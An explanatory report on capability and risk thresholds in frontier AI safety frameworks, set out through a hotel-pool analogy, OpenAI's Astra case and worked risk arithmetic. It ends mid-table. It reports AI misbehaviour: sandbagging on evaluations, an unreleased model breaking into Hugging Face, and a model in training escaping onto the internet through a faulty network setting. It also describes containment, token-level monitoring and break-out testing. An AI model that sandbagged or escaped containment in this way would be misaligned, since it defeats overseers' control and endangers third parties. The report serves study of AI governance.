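# Capability Thresholds and Acceptable Risk in AI Company Safety Frameworks

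## What a risk threshold is and where it sits in managing AI risk

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify, measure and reduce severe risks from its most capable AI models. "Frontier" models are those that match or exceed the most advanced models in existence. The severe risks are mainly that someone might use a model to acquire a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, or that people might lose control of an AI system. Most frameworks rely on thresholds that the company sets in advance. Once a model reaches a threshold, the company must add protections or hold the model back.

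Much of the work behind a threshold like this is engineering, but choosing where to put it also means deciding how large a chance of a very bad outcome is worth taking. The terms for separating the engineering from that choice come from older safety work on machines, medical devices and power stations, and most of them fit AI with little change.

### Risk, safeguards and what is left over

*Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the guide.

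One risk at a hotel with a swimming pool is that a small child drowns. The severity of that harm is clear. Under the ISO/IEC breakdown, its probability depends on how often small children are near the water, how often one falls in, and whether anyone is close enough to pull the child out.

A safeguard is a measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of harm. The hotel could build a shallower pool, fence the one it has, or hang up a warning sign. ISO/IEC rank such measures in that order, with design first, guards second and information last, because a shallow pool stays shallow while people can prop a gate open or ignore a sign. AI safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who may use a model, and security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone who steals them can run). Most of these are more like fences than shallow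 pools, so people can get around them too.

Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, such as the risk a pool still poses after it is fenced. ISO/IEC hold that every product has some residual risk, so they define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, which is a weaker standard than freedom from all risk. They advise standards writers to say "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet" because a buyer might read the latter as a guarantee.

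The hotel therefore needs a rule for deciding whether the residual risk is low enough to open the pool. Such a rule is called a risk acceptance criterion, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists the main types. The hotel could set a numerical limit, say a one in 100,000 chance of a drowning per year (an invented figure). It could follow ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", and keep adding protections until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. It could install the best fence on the market and do nothing more, or it could ask guests to sign a form accepting the risk.

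The same pool can satisfy one of these rules and fail another. A pool with the best fence available may still exceed the numerical limit, and one that meets the limit may fail ALARP because a cheap alarm would make it safer still. Koessler and colleagues point out that the choice between types of criterion can reflect an ethical viewpoint, which people rarely make explicit. A numerical limit emphasizes outcomes and general welfare, while consent emphasizes the individual. Consent works badly where the people at risk never dealt with the company, as would be true of most victims of a biological weapon.

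### Where the estimate ends and the verdict begins

Risk managers in most industries follow roughly the same sequence. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, set it out in five stages, adapted from ISO's general standard:

1. Planning. The organisation decides what it is looking at and sets its criteria, including how much risk it will accept.
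2. Identification. It lists what could go wrong, and by what route.
3. Analysis. It works out how likely and how severe each harm is. The result is a level of risk, which may be a probability, a range, or only a word such as "moderate".
4. Evaluation. It compares that level with the criteria from the first stage and decides whether the risk is acceptable.
5. Mitigation. If the answer is no, it adds safeguards and assesses the risk again, and it keeps going round until the answer is yes.

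Suppose the hotel's engineer estimates the chance of a drowning in the unfenced pool at one in 20,000 a year. The limit is one in 100,000, so the pool stays shut. A fence cuts the chance by 90%, to one in 200,000, and the pool opens. If the owner had set the limit at one in a million from the start, the pool would have stayed shut even with the fence, although the estimated risk would have been the same.

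So the estimate is complete after the third stage. In a case like this one, the fourth stage simply compares the estimate with the limit to decide whether the risk is acceptable. That decision relies on a judgement made at the first stage, when someone chose the limit. The owner could not have determined that number through better measurement.

The standards differ on where that number should come from. ISO/IEC define tolerable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". They also allow cost-effectiveness and the limits of what is achievable to count, and they want the level reviewed as better protection becomes affordable. ISO's separate vocabulary of risk management, which India adopted word for word in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), ties the criteria to the organisation's objectives and circumstances, though it adds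 that they can also derive from laws and standards. This suits the vocabulary's purpose, which is to deal with risks that organisations themselves face. A firm can consult its own objectives when deciding how much currency risk to carry, but an AI company that sets criteria the same way for a product that might kill strangers is in effect treating a public danger as a business risk.

In ISO usage, "risk assessment" covers identification, analysis and evaluation, so it includes deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Read literally, an instruction to a technical team to "do the risk assessment" therefore lets the team decide how much risk is acceptable as well as measure it. Here, "empirical assessment" means only estimating what a model can do, and how likely and how severe the resulting harm is. Deciding how much risk to accept is a normative judgement, one about what ought to be done, which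 evidence alone cannot settle. People dispute how cleanly the two can be separated in practice.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Three kinds of threshold are in use or under discussion for AI, and they differ in what they measure.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations as posing systemic risk, and their providers must evaluate the models, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the systems secure. Companies can measure training compute easily and forecast it before training starts. More compute has tended to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more potential for damage, but both relationships are loose. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using compute only as a first filter, to pick out models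 that deserve a closer look. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, put 98 statements to 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society, and found wide agreement that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which additional safeguards become necessary, such as the ability to give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Companies test for it with model evaluations, which are structured trials of what a model can do. Capability is a better guide to risk than compute is, since the dangers stem from what models are able to do, but it remains a proxy. The skill that helps a chemist find a new drug may help a poisoner find a new toxin. Whether harm follows also depends on how many people want to cause it, how competent they are,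 whether they can get at the model, and how well society has prepared. (Some people also speak of "red lines". In the survey's usage these are capabilities that would be unacceptable whatever the safeguards.)

A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. In a template from Koessler and colleagues, the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power use similar limits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges in its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that risk thresholds give the most direct link between risk and effects on society, but calls them hard to implement at present because reliable estimates are hard to produce for models with so many uses.

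All three could be applied to the hotel pool. The council might inspect any site where builders dig out more than 20 cubic metres of earth, which is a crude but easily checked sign that a pool is being built. It might require a fence round any water deeper than 30 centimetres. Or it might set a maximum yearly chance of a drowning and let the hotel work out how to stay under it. Of the two rules that bear on safety, the depth rule is much easier to enforce, and a sensible council would probably choose it. But in doing so the council would still accept some risk of drowning, both in unfenced water up to 30 centimetres deep and behind the required fences, even if it never calculated that risk.

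Koessler and colleagues count both risk thresholds and capability thresholds as risk acceptance criteria, but not compute thresholds. They recommend that companies first state what level of risk they would accept, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds in day-to-day decisions, because evaluators can test a capability far more reliably than anyone can estimate a risk. The risk threshold would inform those decisions but not determine them. If risk estimates improve, companies could rely on it more.

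This allows a company to set capability thresholds without stating a level of risk on which they are based.

### How thresholds entered AI policy

The first company policies date from 2023. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, credits the idea to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, and describes itself as the first major AI company to publish such a policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 19 September 2023. The policy concerned catastrophic risks, by which Anthropic meant harm on the scale of thousands of people killed or losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. To count, the harm had to come directly from an AI model and be impossible without one. This definition specifies how severe the harm must be but not how likely, so it cannot serve as a risk threshold on its own.

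OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, under which it would score models as low, medium, high or critical in several categories of danger, both before and after safeguards. It would deploy a model only if the score after safeguards was medium or below, and would develop it further only if that score was high or below. The score after safeguards is a measure of residual risk. OpenAI called these levels risk thresholds, but Koessler and colleagues classify them as capability thresholds because OpenAI defined them by what a model can do rather than by the likelihood and severity of harm. "We really need to have science," Aleksander Madry, the company's head of preparedness, told Axios in *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). Science can help grade a model, but it cannot show that medium is the right limit for deployment.

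The AI Seoul Summit turned a practice of a few companies into an international promise. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) reports that on 21 May 2024, 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, agreed to a common set of commitments. Under these commitments, set out in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It would go ahead with a model only if it judged that the residual risks would stay below those thresholds. If no safeguard could keep them there, it would not develop or deploy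 the model.

The commitments were voluntary and gave companies a lot of freedom in setting thresholds. A company could define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards, the setting in which people would use the model, or other factors. It should be possible to assess whether a model had breached the thresholds, and they should align with relevant international agreements that the company's home government has joined, but neither requirement specifies how much risk is intolerable. The phrase "would be deemed intolerable" also leaves open who decides. In practice the company does, since it writes the framework, with input from "trusted actors" that include its home government "as appropriate". The companies did promise to explain how they had decided on their thresholds, and to give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk.

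The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that at the close of the summit, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI.

The companies were free to choose their metric, and they mostly chose capabilities. A month after the Seoul summit, Koessler and colleagues could find no company with clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. They thought it unclear whether the existing thresholds kept risk to an acceptable level. Nearly two years later, Ziosi and colleagues found that capability thresholds were still the usual criterion for accepting risk in frontier AI. They add that this approach mainly captures whether harm is possible and often neglects the outside conditions that make it more or less likely.

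Yet the companies describe their policies in terms of acceptable risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a version since replaced, describes the 2023 original as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". At the French summit, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, brought developers together with people from aviation and nuclear power. The participants accepted that setting a threshold means deciding how safe is safe enough, and that this decision is full of value judgements. The published account of the meeting, also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, adds that putting a number on the threshold can hide how much it depends on those judgements. A capability level with no number attached probably hides this even more. This raises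 the questions of how much risk the thresholds permit and who is entitled to say that this much is acceptable.

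## How company frameworks tie safeguards to capability levels

The frameworks use different terms, but most follow a design that the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described in 2023. A company sets thresholds in advance, matches protections to each one, and is prepared to pause if those protections are missing.

A company first picks a kind of danger to watch and defines a level of ability that would make it serious. It then tests its model and decides whether the model has reached that level. If so, it applies the safeguards that go with the level, judges whether they are enough, and then releases the model, restricts it or holds it back. The testing is mainly measurement, but the other steps also depend on how much risk the company will accept, which frameworks usually express with a word such as "significantly" or "sufficiently".

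The two policies that show the steps in most detail here are version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

### Choosing a danger and defining a level

OpenAI tracks a capability closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The risk must be:

- plausible, meaning that someone can trace a causal path from the capability to a severe harm;
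- measurable, so that tests can follow the capability closely;
- severe, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars;
- net new, in that nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI;
- instantaneous or irremediable, in that people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to put it right.

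Three areas meet OpenAI's criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research itself). The earlier version also included persuasion, but OpenAI removed it in 2025 because it judged that persuasion's harms do not fit the criteria. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a watch list called Research Categories, reasoning that a weapon needs scarce materials and equipment, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. The second reason is a little uncomfortable because it means a grave danger can get looser treatment when it is hard to test for.

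The watch list also includes abilities that could make the tests unreliable, such as "sandbagging", where a model performs worse in an evaluation than it would in real use.

Within each tracked area OpenAI defines two levels. A model at the High level could significantly increase risks that already exist. A model at the Critical level could open up a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Anthropic has no such ladder. It lists four thresholds: help with known types of chemical or biological weapon, help with novel ones, AI systems that hold enough access and autonomy to sabotage the organisations relying on them, and the automation of research in key fields, above all AI research. (Its system cards call the two weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2.)

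Google DeepMind defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. It tests for them with early-warning evaluations and sets an alert below each level so that it can start preparing before a model reaches it. Meta's February 2025 framework starts instead with the catastrophes the company wants to prevent. Meta works out scenarios that could lead to them and asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry one out. This ties the threshold more closely to harm, but whether a model meets it depends partly on what other tools an attacker could have used.

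OpenAI and Anthropic are easiest to compare on biology, because both have two capability levels for it. In the table, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is Anthropic's name for a set of protections it already has in place. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, chooses some of the company's directors.

| Level | What the model can do | Safeguards before release | Safeguards during development | Who signs off |
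|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives "novices" with a basic technical background meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | Protections against misuse that meet OpenAI's High standard | Security controls that meet the High standard | The CEO or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision |
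| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or, with tools and equipment, completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention | Protections that "sufficiently minimize" the risk; no Critical standard specified | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | As for High |
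| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | ASL-3 protections, including filters, access controls, attack exercises and bug bounties | Security controls from the same set; no separate rule for development | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
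| Anthropic, novel weapons | Stands in for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to design and deploy a novel weapon | At least ASL-3 protections, across a wider set of uses; advice to policymakers on detection and response | As for non-novel weapons | As for non-novel weapons |

The lower levels are similar. Each company worries about someone with roughly an undergraduate's training who could not have made a weapon alone. The upper levels differ more. Anthropic has in mind a programme with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top universities, which at present would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. It also limits the threshold to weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. OpenAI's Critical level has no condition about money or staff, and a model could reach it by making a known, regulated agent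 from start to finish without human help. A model could therefore cross one company's upper level without crossing the other's. That would reflect the different dangers the companies have chosen to guard against, not a measurement error.

### Testing the model and deciding whether it has reached the level

OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers. Each test has a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a capability level. OpenAI can then check the result with slower methods, such as laboratory studies, expert red-teaming or trials by outside evaluators. The biological tests cover five stages of developing and using a weapon, from the first idea to release, and include topics such as troubleshooting laboratory procedures.

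A released model will normally refuse to answer questions like these, which could make it look less capable than it is. OpenAI therefore tests a version that rarely refuses, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get better performance from a model after its release.

OpenAI staff write up the test scores in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group makes what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment", weighing the scores along with everything else its members know, including how good the tests are. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for more research.

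Anthropic has moved further from fixed tests. Since 2024, its policy has called for an affirmative case that a model is sufficiently far from a threshold because, Anthropic argues, predefined tests may miss new risks or set off false alarms. In the current version, the company says it cannot specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it contributes to a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic takes this to mean that the rate of progress doubles, in large part because of automated research. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and get three times as much out of each unit, for a ninefold gain. At double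 the rate, they would make two years of progress in one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times.

The arithmetic is clear enough, but Anthropic has had to revise the definition twice since February 2026. The July revision covered the case where AI research would have slowed down by now, but AI tools keep it progressing at its old pace. Research would then be going dramatically faster than it would without the tools. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration and the old trend might well just continue. That decision is reasonable, but it depends on a judgment about which danger deserves a response, and test results could not have settled that.

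Even when a threshold's definition is settled, it can be hard to judge whether a model has crossed it. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but added that ruling out a crossing with confidence was getting harder and took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Anthropic still wrote a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as though the threshold's requirement had partly applied.

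### Applying the safeguards and judging whether they are enough

At the High level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model and security controls while it develops one. At the Critical level, the safeguards must also cover development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model, because a model that can, for example, break into well-defended systems is dangerous even on the company's own computers.

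To choose safeguards, staff first work out how the harm could happen. For each route, they pick protections, a way to measure how well each one works, and a level of performance it must reach. If the risk comes from malicious users, OpenAI might argue that nobody can get the dangerous ability out of the model because it refuses harmful requests and resists "jailbreaks" (prompts written to get around the refusals), that monitors will catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. If the risk is that the model causes harm on its own, OpenAI might argue that the model cannot act alone for long, that it reliably follows instructions, or that it runs in an environment where it cannot do damage.

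OpenAI gives examples of the evidence that would support these arguments, such as how often hired attackers succeed for a given amount of effort and how quickly staff can fix a new jailbreak. It does not publish the results that safeguards must achieve. The findings and an estimate of the residual risk go into a Safeguards Report, and the Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

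"Minimize" alone would mean reducing the risk as far as possible. "Sufficiently" allows OpenAI to stop earlier, at a point it does not name. If a hotel promised a pool fence that sufficiently minimized the risk of drowning, a guest could check that there was a fence but not whether the hotel had kept its promise.

The 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed release only if a model scored medium or below with its safeguards on. The 2025 release rule has no equivalent limit. OpenAI removed the low and medium levels, saying that they had played no practical part in its work. It also stopped re-running the capability tests with safeguards on, which it now considered a flawed approach. Dropping these tests was probably a technical improvement, because a model with safeguards can refuse every question in a test and still comply with a persistent attacker.

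OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "stronger requirements" for what sufficiently minimizing risk means in practice. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible than the old one, but complained that its sections on safeguards included almost nothing about how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

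Anthropic also relies on arguments. It used to attach a list of controls to each capability level, but now finds such lists too rigid for future models. It recommends that any developer whose model reaches a threshold make a strong argument about the risk. For known types of weapon, the argument should show that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using or stealing the model. These recommendations are for the whole industry; Anthropic lists its own plans in a separate column and no longer commits to meeting the recommendations regardless of what its rivals do.

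The word "significantly" leaves open how large an increase in risk counts. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a catastrophic biological attack is 1 in 1,000 a year and a model raises it to 1.2 in 1,000. The model adds a 1 in 5,000 chance of catastrophe every year, or 200 expected deaths a year if the attack would kill a million people. Someone could still call the increase modest because it is only a fifth of the original risk. Two careful people could therefore agree on all these numbers and disagree about whether the model passes. OpenAI's definition of the High level has the same gap, since it uses the phrase "significantly increase".

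OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes the gap easier to see. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May 2026 to explain how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The new document counts incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses as severe harms, a far lower bar than the Preparedness Framework's thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Yet the capability levels hardly change. The top tier for cyber attacks repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word, and the middle tier for biology does the same with High. The laws may well account for the lower figures, and both sets of figures mainly determine which risks are in scope. Still, if OpenAI had derived its levels from an amount of harm, such a large change in the amount would probably have moved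 at least one of them.

In the same document, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", and to write down why it considers the risk acceptable. It also adds safety margins, but it gives no figure for the acceptable level, so readers cannot tell what the margins are added to.

A phrase like "sufficiently minimize" is defensible because risk estimates are too poor for a precise limit to help much, and because it lets experienced people consider factors that no formula covers. But each time they approve a model, they accept a particular level of risk, and outsiders have little way to tell whether it is the same level as last time.

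### Who signs off

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision, and the framework explicitly includes "accepting any residual risks" in that role. The CEO or designee also appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms, and can decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports.

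Anthropic's own experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its deployed models and some internal ones. The report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, give final approval and decide how to proceed with development and deployment. They then send the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose explicit approval is needed only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk from other companies' models.

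Anthropic must get an external review if a report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and leaves out information that a safety researcher would consider important. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time, and it approves the reviewer. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They can publish their disagreements in public reviews, but they cannot stop a release. At least 200 employees also see the full report, which gives them a chance to object.

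At both companies, the people who measure the risk are partly different from those who accept it, which is a strength. But those who accept it run the company that wants to release the model. OpenAI has also reorganised the staff who measure risk. According to *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT that cites the Financial Times, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in late July 2026 and divided the work on biological and cyber risks among other teams. Days later, the company faced the hardest case yet under its framework.

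### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical cyber level

A model reaches OpenAI's High cyber level if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can mount, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. It reaches Critical if, with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

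On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached Critical. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026) reports that OpenAI based this on its own preliminary tests and on assessments by outside experts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI had not formally classified the model as Critical and was still testing it. OpenAI acted anyway, and has said elsewhere that it sometimes treats a model as over a threshold when it cannot show that the model is under it.

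OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It moved the model into isolated test environments, limited its access to networks and tools, and added encryption and monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that development would slow until the right safeguards were ready, as the framework required. OpenAI compared the step with June 2025, when it strengthened its safeguards as its models approached the High level for biology.

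For High capability, OpenAI's framework sets a standard for the security controls the company must have. For Critical, it only requires OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified such a standard. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the company had updated it.

In July, another of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some of the measures OpenAI took that August were responses to this break-in and would probably have come whatever level Astra had reached. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives both the break-in and the level Astra had reached as reasons for strengthening safeguards throughout training.

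Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that after a break-in, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then let individual projects resume once it had assessed them. OpenAI also built a monitoring system that inspects a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a serious breach and staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they should pause the activity.

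This monitoring first covered training and testing with tools, for Astra and other models above a certain capability. After the 7 August finding, OpenAI extended it to every use of Astra that involves tools. That extension clearly followed from the Critical level. So did the strictest isolation rules, which OpenAI applied to Astra and other cyber work because Astra might be Critical. The two-week pause in training models for release and the longer hold on the largest planned training run had both causes.

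OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra. By 18 August, some of its training and testing met the new standards and could continue, while a significant number of projects remained paused. Whether this amounts to the halt that the framework prescribes is debatable. OpenAI could argue that it had not yet designated the model, or that its new requirements were the missing standard. Outsiders cannot settle this from the framework, because OpenAI did not specify in it what a Critical standard must achieve.

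The designation came on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explained that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find new flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". This wording is looser than the framework's "without human intervention", since a person might intervene occasionally without guiding each step. It may only be plain language for a general reader.

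Two days later OpenAI released the model but restricted what people could do with it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company has ever broadly deployed, and the first at Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a limited group of testers would get its strongest cyber functions. For everyone else, OpenAI added safeguards against malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model. OpenAI warned that these safeguards might flag legitimate work as misuse, even work unrelated to security. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may have to review a flagged action, while in software that connects to the model directly, the task stops.

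Reaching the highest level of danger in the framework delayed Astra by weeks and changed the terms on which people could use it, but did not keep it from the public. This is consistent with the framework, which allows the release of Critical models if the safeguards suffice. Sam Altman, the CEO, had said in August that he did not think keeping powerful models to "a chosen few" was a good strategy. His view concerns who should benefit and what risk is worth taking for that benefit, and the framework also puts him in charge of accepting the residual risk.

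### The rewrite and the staged reviews

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. It did so because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by mid-November, which would make the April 2025 text the latest public version.

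Some of its likely contents have come out separately. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for safer training that OpenAI published on 29 September. They cover reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns by trial and reward, but not deployment. OpenAI calls "safety cases" its "aspirational north star". These are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and aviation and nuclear power have long relied on them. The company admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI, and says it is working on a framework to codify these practices.

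OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) is the fullest account so far of the company's current practice. It divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to others. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. During research OpenAI is least sure how the model will behave, so it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. It trains its frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

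Containment had failed another time by then. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reports that on 20 September a model in training exploited a faulty network setting and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a "Control Room" from which staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of the order to stop. Once a model moves to internal use, employees may give it access to the wider internet and to the company's messages and code. OpenAI then relies more on the model behaving well and on monitoring it live.

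The stages address a gap in the 2025 framework, which focused on the release of High models and contained little about the development of Critical ones. The problems in 2026 came from models that OpenAI had not yet released. The company also cites GPT-6.1 Astra, which it did not release, as evidence that the reviews can hold a model back.

At each stage, however, the test is whether the protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access", and OpenAI again does not specify how low the risk must be for protections to count as sufficient. The Safety Advisory Group's role is also less definite than before. Under the 2025 framework, the group was responsible for assessing whether a deployment's safeguards were good enough, though the CEO could overrule it or go ahead without it. In the November account, OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group.

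## How a capability level is translated into an amount of risk

The capability levels in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks do not specify an amount of risk. To get one, somebody has to estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, how often they would succeed with its help, and how much damage they would do. A company can also start from the amount of risk it will accept and work out how capable a model would have to be to exceed it.

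### Why capability is only a proxy

Two equally capable models can carry very different risks, since harm also depends on the attackers, their access to the model and society's defences.

One way to keep these influences apart is to write the expected harm in a year as a product:

expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

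A capable model can raise all four numbers. It can lead more people to try, let them try more often, make each attempt more likely to succeed, and let them go after bigger targets. Safeguards and limits on access reduce the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the model's help. Society's defences, such as vaccines or well-kept backups, reduce the chance of success and the damage.

Capability tests measure only part of the risk, mainly how much the model could help someone who has full use of it. Koessler and colleagues worry that ignoring the likelihood of harm can make thresholds too strict, because attackers may never gain access to the model or society may improve its defences. Ignoring likelihood could equally make thresholds too lax, if a model leads many people to attempt attacks they would not otherwise have attempted.

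### From a risk limit back to a capability

Koessler and colleagues propose a scheme with three steps. The company, or preferably a regulator, first sets a risk threshold.

It then builds a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to harm. For a biological weapon, the account might start with a terrorist group stealing a model's weights, continue with the group planning the weapon, developing it and carrying out the attack, and end with the number of people who die.

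Finally, the company sets the capability threshold at the level where the estimated risk would exceed the limit if it added no safeguards. It uses the same risk model to help choose safeguards that would bring the risk back under the limit. It can also draw on records of near misses and small-scale harm, extrapolate trends, and check how much changing one assumption affects the result.

A complete risk model would include every route to harm, but AI has too many uses for anyone to list them all. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a few key scenarios. Even that would be an improvement, because Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. But the estimate then leaves out any scenario the modellers did not think of, so an AI model's actual risk may exceed the limit even when its estimated risk does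 not.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that serious groups make two attempts a year to build and use a biological weapon, and that each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success. That gives 2 × 0.005 = 0.01 successes a year, or one a century on average. Suppose also that a new model may add at most 0.001 successes a year, or one more every thousand years, compared with a world without that model. (Other baselines are possible, and the choice between them is contentious.)

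A model that multiplies the chance of success by *u* raises the rate to 0.01*u*, so it adds 0.01(*u* − 1). This increase equals 0.001 when *u* = 1.1. The capability threshold is therefore the point at which the model makes attackers 10% more likely to succeed, raising their chance from 0.5% to 0.55%.

Now suppose that safeguards stop 90% of misuse, so that only one attempt in ten gets any help from the model. The added risk falls to 0.001(*u* − 1), and the threshold moves up to *u* = 2. In general,

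*u* = 1 + *L* / (*B* × *m*)

where *L* is the limit on added risk, *B* is the background rate of successes, and *m* is the share of misuse that gets past the safeguards.

If whoever sets the limit makes it ten times stricter, both thresholds drop:

| Limit on added successes per year | Threshold with no safeguards | Threshold if safeguards stop 90% of misuse |
|---|---|---|
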